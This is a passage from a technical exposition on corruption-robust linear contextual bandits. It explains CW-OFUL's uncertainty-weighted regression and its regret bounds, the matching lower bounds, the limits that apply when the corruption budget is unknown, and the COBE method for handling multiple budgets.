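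The parameters suggest two reasons. First, EXP3 has little opportunity to learn which of the 28 candidates is best. With H = d√T = 10,000 there are only 100 epochs, and the formula for α then gives 0.74, so EXP3 makes about three quarters of its draws uniformly at random. Second, even the right candidate helps little at this horizon. With a guess of 128, a typical exploration bonus is still about 30 at the end of an epoch, so LinUCB chooses almost entirely by uncertainty. Without restarts the bonus falls further, but only to about 4 by the end of the run.

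BOB-No-Restart's low regret therefore probably comes from candidates well below C, which enlarge the bonus enough that LinUCB keeps returning to actions that look poor, but not so much that it stops favouring actions with high rewards. The experiments are evidence that a moderately larger bonus helps against these particular attacks. Theorem 1, which covers only candidates of at least C, guarantees sublinear regret against every attack within the budget, but only over much longer runs.

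## CW-OFUL: weighting each observation by its uncertainty

CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL), an algorithm by He and colleagues, prevents a few false rewards in rarely tried directions from dominating the regression. It keeps OFUL's optimistic choice rule and works for action sets that change from round to round. If the learner knows C, its regret is of order d√T + dC against a strong adversary.

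*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* gave the only earlier additive bound without special assumptions on the contexts or the corruption. Its algorithm, Robust VOFUL, has a bound of order d^4.5 √T + d⁴C∞. For T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, the first term is over 30 million. He and colleagues point out that Robust VOFUL is also impractical, because it has to maximise over a non-convex region formed by intersecting exponentially many sets. CW-OFUL adds a single step to OFUL.

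### One round of the algorithm

The learner starts with a ridge penalty λ, a confidence radius β and a threshold α. In round t it does the following:

1. It forms the weighted data matrix Vₜ = λI + Σₛ wₛaₛaₛᵀ from the earlier rounds s < t.
2. It computes the weighted estimate θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ wₛaₛyₛ.
3. It receives the set Dₜ of available actions.
4. It plays the action aₜ in Dₜ with the largest ⟨θ̂ₜ, a⟩ + β uₜ(a), where uₜ(a) = √(aᵀVₜ⁻¹a) is the uncertainty under the weighted matrix.
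5. It gives the new observation the weight wₜ = min{1, α/uₜ(aₜ)}, which never changes afterwards.

The estimate in step 2 minimises λ‖θ‖² + Σₛ wₛ(⟨θ, aₛ⟩ − yₛ)², so an observation with weight 0.1 counts a tenth as much as one with weight 1. If α is very large, every weight is 1 and the algorithm is OFUL. In the theory, α is infinite when C = 0, so a learner that knows there is no attacker does as well as OFUL.

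The learner only has to store Vₜ and the vector Σₛ wₛaₛyₛ. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, list its computation per round as constant, meaning that it does not grow with the number of past rounds.

The weight depends on the current and earlier actions but not on the reward, so the learner can compute it before seeing yₜ. CW-OFUL therefore does not try to detect corrupted rewards. It gives low weight to rewards from new directions and full weight to rewards from familiar ones, whether or not they are corrupted. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) extends the method to nonlinear rewards and describes it as working "without identifying which rewards are corrupted".

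CW-OFUL limits how much any reward, corrupted or not, can change the estimate when it arrives. It does not try to detect corrupted rewards, which would be difficult because the learner has nothing to compare the first reward from a new direction with.

### How the weight grows with experience

Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.1 and the actions are coordinate vectors. Before an action is first played, its uncertainty is 1, so its first observation gets weight 0.1/1 = 0.1. Once its observations have a total weight of 399, its uncertainty is 1/√400 = 0.05. The ratio α/u is then 0.1/0.05 = 2, but weights are capped at 1, so the next observation gets weight 1.

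The data matrix's entry for this action, v, starts at 1. Each play adds the weight 0.1√v until v reaches 100, where the uncertainty is 0.1 and the weight is 1. In ordinary regression each play adds 1, so v reaches 100 after 99 plays. With weighting it takes 182 plays, since v is 99.85 after 181 and 100.85 after 182.

A simple approximation explains this number. While the weight is below 1, each play increases √v, which equals 1/u, by about α/2. After n plays, the uncertainty u is therefore about 1/(1 + αn/2). It reaches α after about 2(1/α − 1)/α plays, which is 180 here. For small α, this is about twice the 1/α² − 1 plays that ordinary regression needs.

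The table compares the two regressions. "Influence" is the largest shift in the estimate that a corruption of size 1 at that point can cause, measured in the norm of the confidence ellipsoid. It equals the weight times the uncertainty.

| Earlier plays | Uncertainty (weighted) | Weight | Influence (weighted) | Influence (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
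| 50 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 182 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 482 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ordinary regression is most vulnerable to corruption in the first few rewards. Weighting removes this weakness but slows learning. After 50 plays, the learner's uncertainty is about twice what it would be without weighting, even if no rewards were corrupted.

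### Why all the lies together count for at most αC

To turn this cap into a guarantee, the proof splits the estimation error into its sources. Each observed reward is yₛ = ⟨θ, aₛ⟩ + εₛ + cₛ, where cₛ is the change the attacker made to it. Since Σₛ wₛaₛaₛᵀθ = (Vₜ − λI)θ, substituting the rewards into the formula for the estimate gives

θ̂ₜ − θ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ wₛaₛεₛ + Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ wₛaₛcₛ − λVₜ⁻¹θ.

The three terms come from noise, corruption and the ridge penalty. The proof measures each in the norm that defines the ellipsoid.

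The corruption cₛ contributes a vector whose length in this norm is |cₛ| wₛ uₜ(aₛ). An action's uncertainty never increases as data accumulate, so uₜ(aₛ) ≤ uₛ(aₛ), and the choice of weight ensures that wₛ uₛ(aₛ) ≤ α. Each corruption therefore contributes at most α|cₛ|, and all of them together contribute at most αC. If every weight were 1, the same steps would only bound the total by C/√λ.

Replacing aₛ by √wₛ aₛ and εₛ by √wₛ εₛ turns the weighted regression into an ordinary one. This rescaling doesn't increase the length of the vectors or the size of the noise, so the usual concentration inequality bounds the noise term by R₀√(d log((1 + T/λ)/δ)), where R₀ is the scale of the noise. This step requires that wₛ not depend on the reward yₛ. If it did, wₛεₛ might not have mean zero, and the inequality would then fail.

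*Ridge penalty.* This term is at most √λ · S, where S bounds the length of θ.

Lemma 4.1 of He and colleagues adds the three bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, θ lies in the ellipsoid in every round if

β = R₀√( d log((1 + T/λ)/δ) ) + αC + √λ · S.

CW-OFUL sets the threshold to α = (R₀√d + √λ S)/C, with λ = R₀²/S², so αC equals R₀√d + √λ S for any corruption budget C. This makes α just small enough that the attacker can shift the estimate by about as much as noise might.

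Take T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100, with R₀ = S = 1 and δ = 0.01. Then λ = 1 and

- α = (3.16 + 1)/100 ≈ 0.042,
- β = 13.6 + 4.2 + 1 ≈ 19.

Adding C = 100 to OFUL's radius of 14.6 would give a radius of about 115. The threshold is lower than in the example above, so a new direction needs about 1,100 plays to reach full weight, compared with 576 in ordinary regression.

### From the radius to the regret bound

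Since θ lies in the ellipsoid, the argument for OFUL applies unchanged, and the regret in a round is at most 2β uₜ(aₜ). We still need to bound the sum of the uncertainties. The elliptical potential lemma does not do this directly, because Vₜ now contains weighted observations.

It does apply to the vectors √wₜ aₜ, since Vₜ is the ordinary data matrix of those vectors. With λ ≥ 1, this gives

Σₜ wₜ uₜ(aₜ)² ≤ 2dℓ, with ℓ = log(1 + T/(dλ)).

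He et al. apply the lemma separately to the rounds with full weight and to the other rounds, but this single application covers both.

When wₜ = 1, the round's term on the left-hand side is uₜ(aₜ)². There are at most T such rounds, so by Cauchy–Schwarz their uncertainties sum to at most √(2dℓT), as for OFUL.

In rounds with wₜ < 1, the weight is exactly α/uₜ(aₜ). Hence

uₜ(aₜ) = wₜ uₜ(aₜ)²/α,

and the sum over these rounds is at most 2dℓ/α. This is the decisive step, because the sum no longer contains √T. He and colleagues note that a more obvious argument, which replaces every weight by a common lower bound, is too crude. It would leave a corruption term that still grows with √T.

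Putting the two groups together,

R ≤ 2β ( √(2dℓT) + 2dℓ/α ).

Now β is of order √d + αC, so multiplying out gives four terms, with constants and logarithms dropped:

d√T + αC√(dT) + d^(3/2)/α + dC.

A larger α makes the second term larger, because lies count for more. A smaller α makes the third term larger, because the learner discards more honest information. At α = √d/C, the second term equals d√T and the third equals dC, which leaves

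R of order d√T + dC.

This is Theorem 4.2 of He and colleagues. In the running setting, its two terms are 10,000 and 1,000.

The bounds below include all constants and logarithms and are calculated at T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100. The maximum possible regret is 2 million.

| Algorithm | Radius β | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| OFUL, if nobody attacks | 14.6 | 440,000 |
| OFUL with C added to the radius | 114.6 | 3,500,000 |
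| CW-OFUL | 18.7 | 780,000 |

The guarantee for CW-OFUL is therefore already informative over a million rounds, although it is nearly twice the bound for OFUL without corruption. The prescribed α is close to the best choice here, since minimising the full bound over α gives α = 0.047 and lowers the bound by less than 1%.

The same inequality limits how many rounds the learner down-weights. Each down-weighted round has uncertainty above α, so it contributes more than α² to a sum that is at most 2dℓ ≈ 230. Therefore, at most 133,000 of the million rounds can be down-weighted, whatever the contexts are.

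For a fixed d, regret keeps the order of the uncorrupted problem if C is at most of order √T, and it stays sublinear if C grows more slowly than T. A multiplicative bound of order dC√T keeps the uncorrupted order only if C is constant, and is sublinear only if C grows more slowly than √T. Because C never exceeds C∞, the result also holds against a weak adversary with C∞ in place of C.

### Two earlier attacks on the weighted learner

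The one-dimensional example in which every widened ellipsoid fails also shows the effect of the weights. In that example, 50 corrupted rewards leave the sum that determines the sign of the estimate at −50. If later actions are ±ε with ε = 0.0071, unweighted regression needs about a million uncorrupted rounds to recover and incurs regret of about 14,000 over those rounds.

For CW-OFUL with R₀ = S = λ = 1, the threshold is α = 2/100 = 0.02. The first lie gets weight 0.02 and the last about 0.03, and the total weight of all 50 is 1.24. The later observations have short vectors and hence little uncertainty, so they get full weight. The sum now starts at −1.24 and becomes positive after about 25,000 honest rounds, which cost the learner about 350. (A heavier ridge penalty would not have helped, because it shrinks the estimate without changing its sign.)

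An attacker who knows about the weights would choose a smaller ε. At ε = 0.0011, the estimate stays wrong for all million rounds, but each mistake loses only 0.0022, so the total loss is about 2,200, or 2.2√T. The corresponding loss for a widened ellipsoid is of order √(CT).

The second attack is the one that defeated LinUCB on two fixed actions with 210 units of corruption, by lowering the first action's reward from 0.7 to 0. Suppose the budget is C = 250 and the learner knows it. CW-OFUL then uses α = 0.0097 and β = 9.5. Ignoring noise in the rewards, regret over a million rounds is roughly

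| Algorithm | No attack | Attack with C = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 160 | 300,000 |
| LinUCB with C added to the radius | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| CW-OFUL | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The attacker can corrupt 357 rewards before its budget runs out. By then CW-OFUL has played the first action 357 times, but those observations have a total weight of only 6.4, and the action's exploration bonus is still about 3.5. The learner is thus far from abandoning the first action, and uncorrupted rewards soon outweigh the corrupted ones. After the same number of plays, LinUCB's bonus would have fallen to about 0.4, too small to make the learner return to the action.

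The drawback is that CW-OFUL plays the worse action about 6,100 times, whether or not anyone attacks, compared with 530 for LinUCB, because discounting early observations keeps both actions' bonuses large for longer. Its regret is still about 30 times smaller than it would be from simply enlarging the radius.

### Why the order cannot be improved

Two lower bounds together show that no algorithm can do much better than CW-OFUL in general. When rewards are uncorrupted, the action set consists of all vectors of length at most 1, and the noise has scale 1, every algorithm has expected regret of at least d√T/(16√3) for some θ. Bogunovic and colleagues proved a second lower bound, of order dC, for a known corruption budget. The worst-case regret is therefore at least the larger of the two bounds, which is at least half their sum, and CW-OFUL matches this up to constants and logarithmic factors.

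The bounds match only in how regret grows with d, T and C, and their constants are far apart. In the running setting, the first lower bound is about 360, while the full upper bound for CW-OFUL is 780,000. This leaves open how much a better algorithm or a sharper proof could gain at a given horizon.

Kim and colleagues show that the dC lower bound also holds when rewards are noisy. Bogunovic and colleagues proved it for rewards without noise, where the attacker can make the actions look exactly alike by subtracting a fixed amount. This no longer works with noise, so Kim and colleagues use a different construction. One of d actions is better than the rest by a small gap of order dC/T, and the attacker hides this gap throughout the run instead of hiding a large gap for a short time. To do so, the attacker changes each reward of the good action so that it follows the same distribution as the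 others. A learner that cannot tell the actions apart plays the good one in about T/d rounds on average, so the total corruption is about (T/d) × (dC/T) = C. The learner loses order dC/T in most of the T rounds, so its total regret is of order dC.

The lower bound of order d√T holds only when the set of actions is rich. With only k fixed actions, the first term can be smaller. For k = 20, it is about 5,500 in Di and Gu's bound, instead of 10,000.

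### A smaller bound when the best action is clearly better

Regret is lower if suboptimal actions are never nearly as good as the best one. Let Δ be the smallest non-zero gap between the best available action and any other, over all rounds. He and colleagues prove that the regret of CW-OFUL is then at most of order

d²/Δ + dC,

up to logarithms. The algorithm is the same and does not need to know Δ.

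The proof changes only the treatment of full-weight rounds. A round costs either nothing or at least Δ, and it costs at most 2β uₜ(aₜ). A costly round therefore has uncertainty of at least Δ/(2β). Since the squared uncertainties sum to at most 2dℓ, the number m of costly full-weight rounds satisfies

m ≤ 8β²dℓ/Δ².

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the total regret from these rounds is at most 2β√(2dℓm) ≤ 8β²dℓ/Δ, which is of order d²/Δ because β² is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The down-weighted rounds add regret of order dC, as before.

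With constants and logarithms dropped, CW-OFUL's bound for d = 10, C = 100 and Δ = 0.5 is 200 + 1,000 = 1,200, and it depends on T only through logarithms. The bound of Li and colleagues is over 4 million here, although their algorithm doesn't need C as an input. When C is known, the analysis of Zhao and colleagues implies a bound of order d²C/Δ, or 20,000.

Because of its constants, the full gap-dependent bound improves on the general one over a million rounds only if Δ exceeds about 0.57. In contextual problems the smallest gap over all rounds is often close to zero, which makes the general bound the useful one. In article recommendation, for example, some user will eventually arrive for whom two articles are almost equally good.

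### Small errors in every round

Misspecified rewards, which are off by up to ε in every round, are a special case of corruption with C = εT, so CW-OFUL has regret of order d√T + dεT. The best known algorithms for misspecification have a smaller second term, √d εT. For ε = 0.001, T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, the total corruption is 1,000, and the second term is 10,000 for CW-OFUL and about 3,200 for those algorithms.

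The difference arises because the bound αC adds up the corruptions as if they all pushed the estimate in the same direction, which small corruptions spread over many rounds can't do very effectively. In ordinary regression, the corruptions shift the estimate by at most √(Σₛ cₛ²) in the ellipsoid norm, which is ε√T = 1 in this example. OFUL with its radius enlarged by 1 would therefore achieve the smaller term.

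If the attacker instead corrupts 1,000 rewards by 1 each, the square root of the sum of the squared corruptions is about 32. Enlarging the radius by that amount gives a corruption term of about 100,000, ten times the term for CW-OFUL. So which defence is better depends on how the attacker spreads the corruption. He et al. leave open whether CW-OFUL can achieve the best rate in both cases.

### Experiments

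The conference version of the paper contains one experiment, in an appendix, which compares CW-OFUL with OFUL and greedy choice in d = 5 dimensions over 10,000 rounds. In every round the learner saw 20 new random actions, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker reversed the sign of the expected reward in each of the first C rounds, for ten values of C from 0 to 450, and the learner did not know C. Averaged over 100 runs, CW-OFUL had slightly lower regret than the other two, and the regret of all three grew linearly with C.

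He et al. interpret the linear growth as support for an additive bound. But T was fixed at 10,000, so a multiplicative term such as C√T would also grow linearly in C. Some linear growth is also inevitable, because the attack makes the worst actions look best for C rounds. An experiment would have to vary T to distinguish the two kinds of bound.

The choice of contexts also favoured the competitors. Fresh random actions in every round satisfy the diversity condition under which greedy choice is provably robust, as He and colleagues note. The weights matter most when the contexts are informative during the attack and uninformative afterwards, as in the one-dimensional example, but the experiment did not include such a case. The appendix gives no values for α and β.

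Kim and colleagues used CW-OFUL as a baseline for their own algorithm on two linear problems, one with constant noise and one with noise that alternated between two levels. The learner had 20 fixed actions in five dimensions and 2,000 rounds. The attacker reversed the sign of every reward from the first round until it had used up a budget of 100 or 300. Kim and colleagues report the results only as curves, averaged over 30 runs.

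They changed the parameters considerably because they thought the theoretical values might be too conservative. With corruption, they multiplied every algorithm's radius by 0.125, so Lemma 4.1 no longer guarantees that θ lies in the smaller ellipsoid. For their own algorithm, whose weights have the same form as CW-OFUL's on linear problems with constant noise, they set α to 16√d/C.

The theoretical threshold would have been hard to use over so short a run. For d = 5 and C = 100, the threshold is α = 0.032, and a single new direction would need over 1,800 plays to reach full weight. With 16√d/C, a few plays are enough. These experiments therefore test a much milder form of uncertainty weighting than the theorem prescribes.

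Tani and Futami compare their algorithm with CW-OFUL only in theory. They point out that CW-OFUL's proof requires noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that the learner must know the scale of that noise, R₀, because it appears in both α and β.

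## When the budget is unknown: impossibility results and the COBE method

CW-OFUL needs the corruption budget C to set its threshold α. Against a strong adversary, no algorithm can fully make up for not knowing C. An algorithm with low regret on clean data must fail at some moderate budget, and the lower its clean regret, the smaller that budget is. Bogunovic and colleagues proved this for two actions, and He and colleagues extended the proof to d actions. But if the attacker has to commit to its corruption before the learner draws its action, COBE does almost as well as a learner that knows C.

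### Two problems with identical rewards

Let the actions be the ten coordinate vectors, with T = 1,000,000 and no noise. Take any algorithm whose expected regret without corruption is at most R = d√T = 10,000.

In the clean problem, the first action gives a reward of 1/4 and the other nine give 1/8. Each play of an inferior action adds 1/8 to the regret, so the algorithm makes at most 8R = 80,000 such plays in expectation. It therefore plays at least one of the nine inferior actions, say the second, at most 80,000/9 ≈ 8,889 times in expectation. By Markov's inequality, it plays the second action at most twice that many times, or 17,778, with probability at least one half.

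In the corrupted problem, the second action pays 3/8 and is the best. Nothing else differs. Whenever the learner plays this action, the attacker lowers the reward from 3/8 to 1/8, which uses 1/4 of a unit of corruption. The learner then sees exactly the rewards of the clean problem, so it makes the same choices (or, if it randomises, the same choices with the same probabilities). With probability at least one half,

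- the attacker needs at most 17,778 × 1/4 ≈ 4,444,
- the learner loses at least 982,222 × 1/8 ≈ 122,800.

The loss is proportional to T, while the attacker's budget is 4R/(d − 1). This is Theorem 4.12 of He and colleagues, which shows that an algorithm with expected regret of at most R on clean data can have regret of order T once C is of order R/d. Theorem 4 of Bogunovic and colleagues is the case d = 2, with C = 2R. It assumes that R is at most T/16, and it holds with high probability if the regret bound on clean data does.

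The proof by Bogunovic and colleagues has a small gap. Its two problems share the same θ but differ in the length of the second action vector. The learner can see that length, so an algorithm could treat the two problems differently. The proof by He and colleagues closes the gap by keeping the actions fixed and changing θ.

### What the limit rules out

Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of order √T + f(C) without knowing C. At C = 0 its regret is of order √T, so for some C of order √T its regret must be of order T. So f(C) must grow at least like C².

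*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2024) derives the same trade-off for other growth rates. A bound of the form T^a + C^b is possible only if b ≥ 1/a, and one of the form T^a C^b only if b ≥ 1/a − 1. Both conditions follow from setting C = T^a, where regret must be of order T. For example, an algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3) without corruption could have a corruption term of C^(3/2) at best.

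Algorithms with regret of only order log T on clean data are the most fragile, because an attacker can defeat them with a budget of order log T, as happened to LinUCB on two fixed actions. Therefore, no regret bound of the form log T plus a power of C is possible against a strong adversary. BARBAR has such a bound against a weak adversary when the gaps between arms are fixed.

The argument does not apply at budgets well below R/d. Bogunovic and colleagues left open whether regret must rise when C is between T^(1/4) and √T, where the C² term in the regret bound for Robust Phased Elimination exceeds √T. CW-OFUL shows that regret need not rise in this range, for fixed d and up to logarithmic factors.

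### A fixed guess for CW-OFUL

He and colleagues replace the unknown C in the threshold by a guess C̄:

α = (R₀√d + √λ S)/C̄, β = 2R₀√( d log((1 + T/λ)/δ) ) + 2√λ S.

The guess C̄ affects only the weights, not the radius. The paper's Theorem 4.9 bounds regret by order d√T + dC̄ if the corruption C is at most C̄, because C̄ is then a valid upper bound and the theorem for a known budget applies. If C exceeds C̄, Theorem 4.9 gives only the trivial bound of order T.

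The regret bound d√T + dC̄ depends on the guess C̄ and not on the actual corruption C, so a larger guess raises the bound even if no one attacks. With C̄ = √T, the two terms are equal, and regret stays of order d√T for every C up to √T. A smaller guess would protect against less corruption and at most halve the bound. In the running setting, the bound is 20,000 for any C up to 1,000, compared with 11,000 for a learner that knows C = 100.

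The guarantee that the ellipsoid contains θ extends past C̄, to C of about 3.5 C̄. In this setting (with unit noise and a failure probability of 1%), the radius leaves room for a corruption shift αC of up to about 14.6, while αC̄ is only about 4.2.

The constants are less favourable. With C̄ = 1,000, α is about 0.0042, and a new direction needs about 115,000 plays to reach full weight. Even with the smaller radius from Lemma 4.1, the full bound over one million rounds is 2.6 million, above the maximum possible regret of 2 million. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about two million rounds. At one million rounds, it is informative only for guesses of up to about 690.

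A larger guess C̄ protects against larger attacks but raises regret on clean data. With C̄ = 10,000, regret is at most of order 110,000 for any C up to 10,000, including C = 0. He et al. point out that this trade-off is optimal. To allow clean regret of order R, the learner sets C̄ = R/d, and Theorem 4.12 shows that every algorithm with that clean regret fails at some budget of order R/d.

The familiar example with θ = (0.7, 0.4) shows the exchange directly. The attacker lowers the first action's mean reward to 0, so the learner sees the same rewards as in a clean problem where that action really pays 0. If it plays the action n times, it loses 0.4n in the clean problem, and the attacker needs 0.7n in the corrupted one. The required corruption is thus 1.75 times the clean regret for any algorithm. Over a million rounds, ignoring noise in the rewards:

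| Algorithm | Plays of the first action | Regret if it really pays 0 | Corruption needed to hide a true 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 300 | 120 | 210 |
| CW-OFUL, C̄ = 250 | 4,600 | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| CW-OFUL, C̄ = 1,000 | 18,300 | 7,300 | 12,800 |
| CW-OFUL, C̄ = 10,000 | 152,000 | 61,000 | 106,000 |

This attack needs more than ten times the guess to succeed, because the guarantee also has to cover harder problems and better attacks.

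### COBE: several budgets at once

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* introduces COBE, which turns an algorithm for a known budget, the *base algorithm*, into one for an unknown budget. COBE runs several copies of the base algorithm, each with a different assumed budget for the total corruption, and discards those whose budget proves too low. RobustBandit also chooses among candidate budgets, but it uses EXP3 and never rules a candidate out.

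The attacker here is a weak adversary, so the relevant measure is C∞. Take CW-OFUL as the base algorithm, with a regret bound of order d√n + db after n rounds if it allows for corruption b. For T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, COBE proceeds as follows:

1. It starts one copy for each of the assumed budgets 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on up to 1,048,576, which makes eleven copies.
2. In every round it draws one copy at random. The copy for 1,024 has a probability of about 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and the last 1/2,048.
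3. The drawn copy chooses the action, and only that copy learns from the reward.
4. After each round COBE compares the copies' rewards. If a copy with a lower assumed budget has done clearly worse than one with a higher budget, COBE drops the lowest budget and restarts all the remaining copies without their data.

A rarely drawn copy receives only a small share of the corruption, as in the parallel procedures of Lykouris and colleagues. The copy for 8,192 plays in one round out of 16, so if C∞ is 8,192, it receives at most 512 in expectation. If pᵢ is the probability of a copy with assumed budget 2^i, COBE runs it with an allowance of

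b = 1.25 pᵢ 2^i + 21 log(T/δ).

The second term accounts for unlucky draws. Because pᵢ halves whenever 2^i doubles, the allowance is about 1,030 for each of the eleven copies at δ = 0.01. The copies are therefore practically the same algorithm with the same settings, and those for larger budgets are safer only because COBE draws them less often.

### How the comparison works

Let Gᵢ be the total reward that copy i has earned in the first t rounds. Dividing it by pᵢ estimates what the copy would have earned if it had played in every round. Let Bᵢ be the copy's regret bound for the rounds it has played, and write L = log(T/δ). COBE restarts if, for some copy i and some copy j with a higher assumed budget,

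Gᵢ/pᵢ + Bᵢ/pᵢ < Gⱼ/pⱼ − 8( √(tL/pⱼ) + (L + b)/pⱼ ).

The left side is an optimistic estimate for copy i, since it adds back all the regret the copy should have incurred. The right side lowers copy j's estimate to account for luck and corruption.

If the lowest assumed budget is at least C∞, every copy is within its allowance with high probability. The left side is then at least about what the best actions would have earned, while the right side is at most that amount, so the method does not restart. A restart therefore shows that the lowest budget was too small.

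Before a restart, a misled copy may cause regret, but the test limits how much. Let copy j be the first whose assumed budget covers C∞. Its own regret bound holds, and no copy with a lower budget can fall far behind it without triggering a restart. Apart from logarithms, the extra regret is at most of order

Bⱼ/pⱼ = d√(T/pⱼ) + db/pⱼ.

If 2^k is the lowest assumed budget, then pⱼ is at least about 2^k/(4C∞). The second term is of order dC∞, because b is of order 2^k. The first term is of order d√T · √(C∞/2^k). Because copy k is misled, C∞ exceeds 2^k, so the first term is at most of order d√T · C∞/2^k. With 2^k ≥ √T, this is at most of order dC∞.

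COBE starts with an assumed budget of about √T instead of 1 because smaller budgets would weaken the last step. They also could not improve the order of the bound, since a learner loses d√T in any case.

Theorem 3 of the paper shows that COBE keeps the regret bound of its base algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing C∞. The paper's additive version uses a form of Robust VOFUL, which is impractical. With a widened OFUL as the base algorithm, the corruption term is of order √(T Σₜ cₜ²), where cₜ is the largest change planned in round t. If T = 1,000,000 and the attacker plans 100 changes of size 1, this expression equals 10,000, although C∞ is only 100.

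He and colleagues remark that CW-OFUL can serve as the base algorithm instead, which gives

R of order d√T + dC∞.

In the running setting with C∞ = 100, this bound is 11,000, the same as for a learner that knows the budget. At C∞ = 10,000, the bound is 110,000, and CW-OFUL with the fixed guess √T has no guarantee.

At this horizon, though, the test is too slow to help much. Suppose C∞ is 5,000 and the corruption has misled the copy for 1,024, which now loses 0.3 per round, while the copy for 8,192 always plays the best action. COBE needs slightly more than a million rounds to detect the difference, even if we drop the constants in CW-OFUL's bound. By then, the misled copy, which plays half of the time, would have lost about 150,000.

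### Why COBE does not contradict the lower bound

COBE with CW-OFUL has clean regret of order d√T, so by Theorem 4.12 some attack with C of order √T must cause regret of order T. Yet its regret bound at C∞ = √T is still of order d√T. The two results are compatible because C and C∞ are different measures of corruption.

In the two-problem attack, the attacker changes a reward only when the learner plays the second action, so a budget of 4,444 is enough. An attacker who must commit before seeing the learner's action has to plan the change for every round where some copy might play the second action. If that could happen in all one million rounds, C∞ is 250,000, and COBE's bound of order dC∞ exceeds the maximum possible regret.

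COBE's random draw forces a weak adversary to use more corruption than a strong one. Suppose the actions are fixed and only the copy for the largest budget would play the second action. COBE draws this copy once in 2,048 rounds on average, and the copy keeps choosing the second action until it is drawn. To corrupt one of its rewards by 1/4, a weak adversary has to plan the change about 2,048 times, which adds about 512 to C∞. A strong adversary can wait for the draw, so it needs only 1/4 in total.

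A rarely drawn copy therefore has no special protection against a strong adversary. Each of the eleven copies allows for corruption of about 1,030, so an attacker with a budget of about 11,300 can exceed every allowance, even though COBE has copies for budgets of up to a million. Up to a logarithmic factor from the number of copies, the attacker's budget is of order √T, as the lower bound requires.

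For a deterministic learner, such as CW-OFUL with a fixed guess, C and C∞ coincide, so the lower bound applies to both.

The difference between the adversaries is larger still when the best action is clearly better than the rest. For a fixed set of actions and a unique best action with gap Δ, an extension called G-COBE has regret of order

min{√T, 1/Δ} + C∞,

leaving out d and logarithms. It first uses the procedure above to find a candidate, the action that the copy with the lowest assumed budget plays most often. It then plays this candidate in most rounds and, with a small probability, runs a version of COBE that may choose any other action. If the candidate's lead turns out to be too small, G-COBE returns to the search with a higher assumed budget. Against a strong adversary, no such bound can hold when the budget is unknown, because clean regret of order 1/Δ would make a budget of that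 order sufficient to cause linear regret.

### The same separation for independent arms

Wang, Zuo and colleagues study k independent arms and find the same separation. When the budget is unknown, a strong adversary with C of order √T can cause linear regret in any algorithm whose clean regret is of order √T. A weak adversary needs C∞ of order T to do the same against the best algorithms. They attribute the difference to randomisation, since BARBAR and similar methods rely on the attacker not knowing which arm the learner will draw next.

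Their algorithm for a known budget plays all surviving arms equally often. After n plays each, it discards an arm whose average reward trails the highest by more than

2( √( log(2kT/δ)/n ) + C/n ).

When the budget C is known, the algorithm with a suitable stopping rule has regret of order √(kT) + kC, up to logarithmic factors. When C is unknown, the algorithm runs in phases of doubling length and halves its guess for C from one phase to the next, much like Robust Phased Elimination. This gives regret of order √(kT) + kC². For k = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, the bound is about 103,000, compared with 4,200 for a known budget.

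The known-budget algorithm with a fixed guess of √(T/k), which is 316 here, satisfies the same bound without phases. If C is below the guess, its regret is of order √(kT) + k√(T/k), or about 6,300. If C is above the guess, kC² exceeds T, so the bound holds trivially for rewards between 0 and 1. For C = 100, the fixed guess gives a guarantee about 16 times smaller than the bound. Wang, Zuo and colleagues describe the quadratic term as tight, but the lower bound only rules out a smaller power of C in a bound of this form. It doesn't show that regret must grow like C² at every budget.

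Methods that select among copies with different assumed budgets also have two multiplicative bounds, of order √(kC) T^(2/3) and kC√T. Leaving out k, the first is smaller than the additive bound once C exceeds T^(4/9), or about 460 for a million rounds. Like CW-OFUL with a larger guess, the method with this bound tolerates larger attacks but has higher regret on clean data, of order T^(2/3).

### Replacing random contexts by a fixed set of actions

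When contexts are random, a learner can also use an algorithm designed for a fixed set of actions. Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2023) introduced this reduction for independent and identically distributed contexts. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) extends it to contexts that follow a Markov chain, in which each action set depends on the one before.

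The idea is to choose among candidate values for θ instead of among actions. For a candidate φ, let g(φ) be the average of the actions that a greedy learner would play if φ were the true vector:

g(φ) = E[ the action a in D with the largest ⟨φ, a⟩ ],

where the expectation is over the random action set D. The vectors g(φ) form a fixed set, and an algorithm for fixed actions chooses one of them in each round. The learner then plays the best available action according to the corresponding φ. Its expected reward is ⟨θ, g(φ)⟩, exactly as if it had played g(φ) in a linear bandit with a fixed set of actions.

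For example, suppose that half of the users bring the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other half bring (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.2). If both coordinates of φ are positive, then, ties aside, there are only three possible averages:

| Candidate φ | Action for each kind of user | g(φ) | Expected reward if θ = (0.7, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.4) | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.56 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) and (0.6, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.41 |
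| (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) and (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.6) | 0.24 |

The learner now has a bandit with three fixed actions, and it can plan and eliminate as Robust Phased Elimination does.

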